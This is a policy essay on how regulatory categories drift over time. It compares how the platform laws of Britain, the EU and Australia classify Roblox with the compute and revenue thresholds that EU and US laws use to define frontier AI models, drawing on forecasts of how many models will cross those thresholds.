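# How regulatory categories drift and what that implies for defining frontier AI

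## How a legal category is drawn and how it moves

A regulatory category is a class of companies, services or products that a law singles out for particular duties. Legislators create one to impose heavier rules on some businesses than on others, and they often decide membership with a threshold condition, a measurable test such as a number of users. The online safety laws that Britain, Australia and the European Union have passed since 2021 contain several such categories. The EU and three American states have since written comparable definitions for the most capable AI models, commonly called frontier models.

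What a legal category covers usually changes over time, as services grow or shrink, ministers amend thresholds, regulators rule on borderline cases, and companies launch products the drafters did not foresee. Category drift is any such change in coverage, whether or not the text of the law has changed. The platform laws have been in use longer than the AI laws, so they offer the closest evidence of how a definition of frontier AI might work after companies, ministers and courts have applied it for a few years.

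### One service, three answers

Roblox is an online service where people build games and play those built by other users. Regulators in Britain, the EU and Australia have each classified it under their own law, and their classifications differ.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, places Roblox in Category 1, the most heavily regulated class of online service under the Online Safety Act 2023, along with TikTok, YouTube and X. Its *Register of categorised services* describes Roblox as a "gaming service", but this doesn't affect the result because Category 1 depends on the number of British users and on certain features. Fortnite and Steam are also gaming services, but they are in Category 2B, which has a lower user threshold.

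The EU's Digital Services Act has a top tier for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. The European Commission added Roblox to that tier on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), Roblox counts as an online platform because its users can disseminate third-party content to the public. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) called it the first dedicated gaming and creation platform to join the tier.

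Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts on any "age-restricted social media platform". In November 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, told Roblox that the rule did not apply to it (eSafety, *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age*). This was because eSafety regards Roblox as primarily an online gaming service (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026, *Social media minimum age restrictions*), a view it still held in late March 2026 (eSafety, *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs*).

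These decisions can all be correct, because each regulator applied a different test for a different purpose. Australia's category determines whether a 14-year-old may have an account, while the British and European ones add duties such as risk assessment and transparency to a service that remains open to children. Roblox is still regulated in Australia even though it falls outside that category. Gascoyne and colleagues describe a legally enforceable notice that required the company to explain its defences against grooming and sexual extortion, with penalties of up to 825,000 Australian dollars a day for failing to respond.

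### What a test can measure

Section 63C of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 covers a service only if enabling online social interaction is its sole purpose or a significant one, and if users can interact with each other and post material. eSafety's *How to assess if a service is an age-restricted social media platform* turns the section into eight steps. A purpose is significant when it is important and meaningful rather than incidental, and the regulator sets no percentage of users or time spent. How people use a service outweighs how the company describes it. The last step deals with carve-outs, which are named exceptions that remove a class of services from the category. One covers services whose sole or primary purpose is to let people play online games together.

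Roblox's position depends on the difference between "significant" and "primary". A game can meet the main definition because it has a significant social purpose, yet still fall outside the category because its predominant purpose is play. To find the predominant purpose, eSafety suggests imagining the service without a given feature and estimating how many users would keep using it. Ikonomou and Crivellaro, in *Roblox escapes under-16s social media ban for now*, report that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, applied this test by asking whether children would still use the messaging function to chat if the gameplay disappeared. A purpose test like this can follow a service as it evolves, but its result is uncertain because it depends on a judgement about users' hypothetical behaviour, and two careful assessors could disagree.

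Britain defines Category 1 services by size and features. A service qualifies if it has more than 34 million monthly users in the United Kingdom and a content recommender system (software that selects what each user sees). It also qualifies with more than 7 million such users if it has a recommender system and lets people forward or share other users' content. Nobody has to decide what the service is for, so a game, a discussion forum and a messaging app can fall into the same category. Disputes are instead about how many users a service has and what qualifies as a recommender system.

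The EU combines size with type of service, so its threshold of 45 million users applies only to online platforms and online search engines. Companies report the user figures themselves. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts Roblox's declared total at 46.6 million, 1.6 million above the threshold, and notes that the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing how they were calculated.

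User numbers are better suited to laws about what people encounter online than to frontier AI laws, which are meant to prevent rare disasters. California, New York and Illinois all define a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model with few users, or one that a company has never released, could cause such a disaster. Legislators have therefore looked for something they can measure earlier, and have mostly chosen the resources used to build the model.

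### Training compute

An AI model of the relevant kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts step by step as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations) and written as a power of ten. Because it is a total rather than a speed, the same training run has the same training compute on a slow computer as on a fast one.

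American law repeatedly uses the figure of 10^26 operations, or 100 million billion billion. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 20,000 such chips running together nonstop would take about 58 days. The EU's figure, 10^25, is a tenth as large, and the same chips would reach it in under six days.

California's definition, as quoted by the state's Department of Technology, counts the operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model is a frontier model because the total, 1.1 × 10^26, passes the 10^26 threshold, even though neither stage does so alone.

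Compute appeals to legislators because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate a run's total compute before starting it. California's statute sets similar practical criteria for revising its definitions. When the Department of Technology recommends changes, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The purpose test that kept Roblox out of the Australian category would do badly on all three criteria.

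Compute is a weak criterion because it measures an input, while the laws are concerned with what a model can do. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists ways in which compute fails to track capability. Better training methods reach the same ability with fewer operations. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, passes on much of the larger model's ability with little compute. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training, while they answer a question. She concludes that models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

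American legislators add a test of company size to the compute threshold for models. Under the three state laws, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law, as set out in bill A. 9449 (New York State Assembly, 2026), requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The civil penalties in section 1427, up to one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones, also apply only to large developers. A young laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and face neither the framework requirement nor those penalties.

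The EU's AI Act also uses another kind of test, which compares a model with its rivals. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The standard therefore changes automatically as the leading models improve. Applying it requires measuring capability, so the Act uses compute as a stand-in.

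### Four ways a line moves

Political scientists have names for the ways rules change without being openly repealed. Jacob Hacker popularized one of them, policy drift, in "Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State" (2004), a study of American social policy. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen added more types in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen defined them concisely in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). These works cover pensions, training systems and parliaments, but most of the types also fit regulatory categories well.

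The simplest way to change a legal category is to amend the text. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish displacement, "the removal of existing rules and the introduction of new ones", from layering, "the introduction of new rules on top of or alongside existing ones". New York's 2026 amendment was literally displacement, since it repealed and replaced the whole article on frontier models that the legislature had passed the year before. Australia's communications minister used layering in March 2026, leaving the purpose test unchanged and adding a condition to the rules beneath it. A service now belongs to the category only if it also has a recommender feature or at least one of three features that users must log in to reach: an endless feed, feedback such as like counts, or posts that expire.

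Gascoyne and colleagues describe the Australian change as a narrowing, and the wording of the definition did become narrower. But the regulator announced that it still considered the same ten platforms age-restricted. An amendment can therefore change a definition without changing what the category contains. A category's contents can also change while the wording of the law stays the same, and the remaining ways of moving a line work like this.

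A legal category can move when a regulator applies its existing text to something new. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, reasoning that it is a "hybrid service" that can search the web. Slaughter and May point out that the Digital Services Act predates mainstream conversational AI. Ofcom reached a narrower result under its own statute. It placed ChatGPT's search function in Category 2A, the British class for large search services, and added that this was not a finding about the whole chatbot. The nearest term in the literature is conversion, "the changed enactment of existing rules due to their strategic redeployment", but the fit is loose. Conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense involves people who turn a rule to their own ends, whereas a regulator that meets an unfamiliar product may only be trying to apply the rule as its drafters would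 have wished.

The text can also stay the same while the world changes. This is passive drift, which Hacker called simply "drift" and defined as a change in how a policy operates, or in its effects, without significant change in its structure. Mahoney and Thelen describe it as "the changed impact of existing rules due to shifts in the environment". Hacker studied American social programmes that survived attempts to cut them but protected people less, because work and family life had changed and legislators had not updated the rules. He stressed that this inaction was often political, since opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a programme could still block updates to it. The drift is called passive because the text doesn't change, even if people are working hard to keep it that way.

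Passive drift can run in two directions at once, as it does with the 10^26 line. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the figure when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The category is quickly taking in more models, but it may also be missing more capable ones, since each improvement in training lets a developer do more without reaching the line. The $500 million revenue line drifts too, because inflation lowers its real value every year.

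Drafters can guard against some of this drift. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the Union's population, and Article 33 has the Commission adjust the number if the population changes enough. No comparably simple index exists for the ability of AI models.

The last way a category changes is reclassification, in which the legal line stays where it is and a company crosses it by changing its product, its measurements or its description of itself. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated WhatsApp as a VLOP in January 2026 because Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers that Meta had added to the private messaging service, had 51.7 million monthly users. Companies can also move out of a category. The Commission ended the designation of the adult site Stripchat in May 2025, which it can do when a platform's user numbers fall below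 the threshold. Roblox's declared total would also fall below the threshold if it dropped by about 3.5 per cent. In Britain, a company can ask Ofcom to remove its service from the register, and Ofcom must reassess the service if it accepts that a relevant change has occurred.

Australia's new condition shows how a drafter can anticipate such moves. A company could take its service out of the category by removing its recommender and all three logged-in features, but not by switching them off by default, because a feature still counts if users can turn it on.

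The typology of gradual change has no separate name for reclassification. It focuses mainly on people who reshape or reinterpret rules, and a company that redesigns its product to suit a definition does neither. This omission matters for frontier AI because a developer controls most of what the definitions measure, including how it trains a model, how it counts the computing operations and which company owns the model.

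### The AI definitions in December 2026

The California, New York and Illinois laws share nearly all their wording. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) is the codified version of New York's law, last revised in April 2026. The enrolled text of Illinois SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the 10^26 and 500 million dollar figures, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the match with California and New York. Maldonado reports that the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan text in the U.S. House, matches California's definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, keeps the compute figure but sorts companies differently.

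| Law or draft | Which models | Which developers bear heavier duties | Who can change the line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(64) and 51 | Models with high-impact capabilities; the Act presumes these above 10^25 operations, and the developer may rebut the presumption | Any provider of a model with systemic risk, whatever its revenue | The Commission, by delegated act | Duties on model providers since August 2025 |
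| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | The legislature; official reports from 2028 may recommend changes | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | The legislature; official reports from 2029 may recommend changes | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
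| FRONTIER Act (House bill text) | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, "large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending; "very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, upwards only | Not law |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must either accept the extra duties or, as Maldonado describes the rebuttal, show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Under every American text in the table, the same model is not a frontier model. The EU can also directly designate models below the 10^25 threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the Washington think tank.

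The American texts share a compute figure but differ in their company tests. Among companies that have trained a model above that figure, one with $100 million of revenue and $4 billion of AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not in California. A company with $600 million of annual revenue and $300 million of AI spending over the same period would be a large developer in California but not under the FRONTIER Act. New York's law has its own exemption for accredited universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI, and for the Empire AI research consortium.

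Most future changes to these definitions will depend on delegated power, the authority that a legislature gives a minister or regulator to change the details of a law. The EU has given this power to the Commission, which can amend the thresholds under Article 51(3) as algorithms and hardware improve. In the states, legislatures have kept the decision and ask officials only for advice.

The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. Section 3(f) requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it captures the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and excludes others, and to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency in doing so. With more efficient algorithms, models can reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill permits only increases.

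The ways legal categories move suggest three predictions for the frontier AI definitions. They will widen as more developers reach the fixed thresholds and officials apply the old wording to new kinds of product. They will also lose coverage as lobbying narrows the text and capable models come to need less compute than the thresholds specify. And companies will avoid them by changing how they train models, count training operations or organise the business that does the training.

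## The view that frontier AI definitions will widen

When a law sets its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. A leading company crosses it first, and other developers follow as their budgets rise and chips get cheaper. The category covers more models each year through passive drift, without anyone amending the law.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, argues that this is happening to the frontier AI definitions. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. Mike Sexton of Third Way, another Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), which calls for a definition that officials can update as models improve. Both take their figures from Epoch AI.

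### Counting models above a fixed line

In Epoch's central projection, the largest training run grows about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that always trains at a tenth of the leader's scale crosses any fixed compute threshold about 18 months after the leader, and one that trains at a hundredth crosses it about three years after. Many more developers train at the smaller scales, so the number crossing the threshold tends to be larger each year than the year before.

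*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed thresholds for training compute. It estimates how each year's new models will be distributed by training compute, working mainly from Epoch's dataset of notable models, and counts those above each threshold. It also tests a relative threshold, which covers any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far.

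| Line | Models above it, end of 2026 (median) | Models above it, end of 2028 (median and 90% range) | New models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 77 | 165 (103 to 306) | About 44 in 2027 and 2028 |
| 10^26 operations | 24 | 81 (45 to 148) | About 28 in 2027 and 2028 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | Not a running total | Not a running total | 14 to 16 |

The totals for the fixed lines are cumulative because a model that has crossed one stays above it. To make all three lines comparable, the last column uses the difference between the medians for 2026 and 2028. A relative line would catch a steady number of new models each year, about a third as many as the EU's line and half as many as the American one.

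Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method. It first projects the size of the largest training run from the money spent on chips, the computing power that money buys and the length of the run. With its inputs for early 2025, about $3 billion buys roughly 83,000 chips at $36,000 each, and at 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second those chips perform 3.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Epoch's separate estimate for Grok 3, from the same period, is 4.6 × 10^26. The paper then assumes that each year's other models are distributed below the largest run as they have been since 2010.

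Maldonado cites Epoch's median forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, after which Epoch's runs about a year ahead. Raising the threshold tenfold would only delay the growth. Epoch projects that models above 10^27 will appear about a year after those above 10^26, and that there will still be more than 100 by 2030.

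Epoch's forecasters tested the method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting how many new models would appear above four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions missed by five models on average, and by 8.5 when the method was fitted to data up to 2019. Both forecasts depend on the same dataset, which leaves out models that companies have never disclosed, although the American laws cover those too. The dataset also counts a model and its later refinements once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are a single entry. A regulator that counted substantial modifications separately would get a higher total.

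### How the forecasts have fared

Public data are not yet enough to confirm the forecast for 2026. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations, the newest from mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. Only Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. Developers often withhold the details needed for a direct calculation, so Epoch infers some figures from benchmark scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model near a threshold could be on either side of it.

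To reach the median of 77 by the end of 2026, developers would have had to add 44 models in about 18 months, or between two and three a month. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2025, they added just over one a month. Such an acceleration is plausible. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex.

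The forecast looks less secure for the largest models. Its median was two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, but the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You estimated that no new 10^27 run of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, would appear until 2027. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of that size would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. Companies had also found that they could improve a model more cheaply after pretraining. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it.

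A pause in the growth of the largest training runs would do little to stop the number of models above 10^26 FLOP from rising. When Epoch's forecasters varied one input at a time, that number depended more on how many models developers release, and how compute is spread among them, than on spending on the largest run. In their conservative scenario, spending on the largest run levels off after the chip clusters already under construction are finished, and 61 models still pass 10^26 by 2030. Their aggressive scenario has 528, and in both scenarios 10^26 is an ordinary size for a notable model by then.

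The supply of chips has also grown. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to about two million of Nvidia's H100s. If one developer could run them all as a single cluster, at the useful speed assumed above, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 28 hours.

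### Adding cases and removing them

The second part of the argument concerns the incentives of officials and campaigners. An official who leaves out a model that later helps to cause a disaster will be blamed for it, while the burden of including a harmless model falls on a developer few voters have heard of. Campaigners have similar incentives, because getting a company covered is a visible success and no safety group gains supporters by asking for one to be released. On this account, exceptions keep widening the definition, much as the European Commission has kept adding services to the top tier of the Digital Services Act.

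The procedure in the EU's AI Act also favors a wider category. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model must wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Some incentives, however, favour a narrower category. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who had helped draft the risk sections of the EU's code of practice for these models also asked for a higher threshold. Regulators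 have their own reason to keep the category small, because they have to supervise the models in it. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety.

Even so, the EU threshold did not change. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but by April 2026 it still hadn't committed to one. This supports a weaker version of the argument, in which officials don't have to want new cases. If they put off raising the threshold, more models will cross it as training runs grow.

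### What a wider category costs

Maldonado describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax". Developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk would have to write risk frameworks, undergo audits and file reports. In the EU, providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce systemic risks, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover, or ask them to withdraw a model.

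A wider definition could cover the developers of some models on Epoch's list. These include a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and Inflection-2, which its developer said in 2023 had used 1.0 × 10^25. Neither is among the seven models, each from a different company, that Sexton named as the frontier in May 2026. Maldonado does not estimate what compliance would cost such developers.

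Her other concern is dilution. Exceptional duties make sense for a few exceptional models, but less so for a category with hundreds of members. Supervision would also get thinner, since forty specialists would each have about two models if the median forecast of 77 for 2026 is right, and about four at the 2028 median of 165. Epoch's forecasters conclude that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either expand or move it. Some regulatory frameworks use an older threshold of 10^23 operations, which at least 324 models had probably passed by May 2025.

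### Whether widening is a fault

All of this assumes that the category was meant to stay small. The evidence for that is better in Europe than in America. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, then made by "a handful of companies". Article 3(64) also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the EU category fills up with models far behind the leaders, it no longer fits its own definition, and the provider's right to rebut the presumption only partly corrects this.

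The American state laws define catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by the number of deaths or dollars of damage. A model that can help someone kill more than 50 people can still do so after a rival releases a better one. On that reading, the law is working properly when its category grows, because the number of dangerous models is growing too. Better training methods strengthen this argument. Epoch cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Even at the low end, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 would match one that needed about 10^27 in 2025. Later models above the threshold could therefore be more dangerous than the ones it was meant to cover.

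A threshold set relative to the leading models would stop covering such models once the leaders were far enough ahead. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with numerical estimates of training compute, only six are within a factor of ten of Grok 3. A threshold at one-tenth of Grok 3's compute would already exclude GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Defenders of a moving threshold can answer that a model's danger also depends on the conditions it is released into. The Commission's 2024 text allows for "potential societal adaptation", meaning that hospitals, banks and software companies may learn to withstand what last year's models can do. Regulating one more model may also achieve little once dozens share the same ability. Who is right therefore depends on how fast defences improve compared with how fast dangerous abilities spread, which can't be determined by counting models.

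The number of regulated companies may also grow much more slowly than the number of models, since one company can release many models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The compliance-tax argument is stronger against the EU's threshold than against the American ones, because the EU has no comparable revenue test and smaller developers are more exposed there.

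### What this view predicts

If the widening view is right, the number of models above each fixed threshold will rise every year without any amendment, even in years when the largest training runs stop growing. Most of the newly covered models will come from developers well behind the leaders. If the Commission raises its threshold, the count will fall and then rise again.

If coverage shrinks instead, some of the most capable models should fall below the threshold. If companies avoid the definitions, models should cluster just under it, whereas ordinary growth would carry models through the threshold without leaving a gap. Europe should provide the most direct test, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

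## The view that the definitions will cover less over time

A definition of frontier AI could cover less over time because politicians narrow its text, or because they leave the text alone while developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less training compute. An amendment leaves a public record of dates and votes, but the second process, passive drift, does not. A legislature can prevent narrowing amendments by refusing to act, but it can stop passive drift only by changing the law or letting an official do so.

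### Narrowing the text

The political argument is that a frontier AI law imposes costs on a few companies that have lawyers, lobbyists and a reason to study the bill closely. The benefit is a slightly lower chance of a rare disaster for everyone. Nobody can point to a disaster that a risk framework prevented, so years without an accident look like evidence that the law is too strict. On this reasoning, companies press constantly for a narrower law, while the public presses for a wider one only after something has gone wrong.

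Raising the threshold is the most visible way to narrow a definition, and it is easy to present as a routine update because training runs do grow. Each exemption, such as New York's for universities, gives the groups just outside it a reason to ask for the same treatment. Removing an official's power to update the law attracts the least attention, because no model leaves the category immediately. It matters later, when the threshold needs lowering and no official has the authority to do it. The FRONTIER Act partly removes this power by allowing the threshold to be raised but not lowered.

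A small change of wording can also narrow a law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The earlier version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with comparable performance, while the final text required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above 100 million dollars. The final definition was narrower because a model had to meet both conditions instead of either one.

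The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that all companies in the industry have the same interests. A company already subject to the duties may want its rivals to be covered too, and would then lobby for a wider definition.

### The same ability with less compute

The definitions could also cover less over time for technical reasons, even without lobbying. Training compute becomes a poorer guide to capability whenever developers find better model designs, cleaner data or more effective training procedures, because each lets them reach the same capability with fewer operations.

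Researchers usually measure the rate of progress by choosing a score on a standard test and listing the models that have reached it. They keep each model that used less compute than any before it, and the slope of the line through those models gives the rate.

Suppose a developer needs just over 10^26 operations to build a model with some dangerous ability, enough to make it a frontier model under the three state laws. Once the compute required has halved, a rival can build a model with the same abilities using about 5 × 10^25 operations, and that model falls outside the American definitions. The original model remains covered because its own training compute hasn't changed. The EU's presumption would still apply to a rival's model after three halvings, at about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, but not after a fourth, at about 6.25 × 10^24.

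How quickly this happens is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives his personal estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, reaches higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), based on models released between 2023 and 2025. An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three slower estimates.

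| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Halving time | Time for three halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier estimates | About 3 to 4 times | 6 to 8 months | 18 to 24 months |
| Ho, low end | 2 times | 12 months | 36 months |
| Ho, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 11 months |
| Ho, high end | 50 times | 2.1 months | 6 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2.9 months | 9 months |
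| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2 months | 6 months |

If Ho's best guess is right, an ability that took 10^26 operations when California's law came into force in January 2026 takes about 1.25 × 10^25 now. But he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, tests become too easy within a few years, and companies can train models to do well on them. Including error bars, the published estimates he collected range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction in compute a year.

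Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once developers can build a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the threshold has to come down. If the compute needed keeps falling, developers will eventually be able to build such a model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A compute threshold would be useless if one consumer chip were enough.

### Computing while answering

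A model also uses compute each time it answers a question, which is called inference, and no threshold counts that compute. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, and they generally do better on hard problems when they are allowed more steps. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed scores on a mathematics competition rising with both the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each answer.

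Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A model pretrained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 powers of ten, performing roughly like a model pretrained with 10^27. Judged by its pretraining compute alone, it would fall outside every definition.

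Ord adds that most techniques stop helping after a certain amount of extra inference, and that the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Extra inference also has to be paid for on every use, but this may not limit the danger for long, because the cost falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens (fragments of words) to solve 27 per cent of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same.

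OpenAI's models show that capabilities can improve greatly without a much larger training run. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so later training would have had to add another 6.2 × 10^25, about 1.6 times the original run, for a successor to cross the American threshold of 10^26. Reinforcement learning was still a small part of training compute for o1 and o3, so both probably stayed below the threshold, although they were far better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4o.

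### What the pretraining era gave regulators

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why lawmakers relied on compute. While larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, regulators could see who was buying scarce chips, roughly predict what a run would produce, and focus on a few rich companies.

Caputo wrote in early 2025, after reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large training runs. One explanation was a shortage of text. He cited an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models already seemed to use around 15 trillion. He called the highest level of ability that pretraining alone can reach under such limits the "pretraining frontier". If the leading companies stop there, they need fewer chips for pretraining, chips get cheaper, and more companies reach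 the same level. The difference between a dangerous model and an ordinary one then comes from methods that a measure of pretraining compute leaves out. He also doubted that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute could cover reasoning models without being stretched a good deal.

The phrase has since come to cover reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models of the same name, adds up training compute by the method in the EU's guidelines, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The count includes every reinforcement learning stage, and even the 32 chips running the models that graded answers during each stage. The larger model came to 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU figure.

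The definitions still don't count the compute used to run a model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found no duty in any of them that depends on it. Caputo had proposed that cloud companies report customers who use much more compute to run a model than its developer used to train it. Ord objects that such a rule depends on what someone does with a model, so the same model could be regulated one day and exempt the next. He suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models trained in a way that lets them benefit from long reasoning, though he concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

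### Where the compute goes

Spending figures show a moderate shift from developing models to using them. Reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 compute bill at 3 billion dollars for training, 1 billion for research and 1.8 billion for inference, so inference took about 31 per cent. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split between R&D and inference. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 are about 4.1 billion dollars for R&D and 2.7 billion for inference, which is 40 per cent of the total.

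These totals are weak evidence that models now get more of their ability from inference, because a company's inference bill also rises when it gains customers, even if each answer takes no more computing. They are better evidence that the thresholds measure little of the computing companies do. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that companies spend most of their research compute on experiments and other work that never becomes part of a released model. Developers use experiments to discover how to train the next model with fewer operations.

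The division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning is harder to find. Ho says developers publish too little about their later training stages for anyone to estimate a trend. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question on a small scale with chess. They pretrained models on human games, trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles, and looked for the division of compute that produced the best player at each total budget. For one small model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. If frontier models behave the same way, a count that stopped at pretraining would miss a larger share of the total each year.

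### Replies to the technical argument

The three state definitions already count operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Caputo's criticism about training after pretraining does not apply to them. They still do not count operations used for inference, and they miss a developer that needs fewer operations to train a comparable model.

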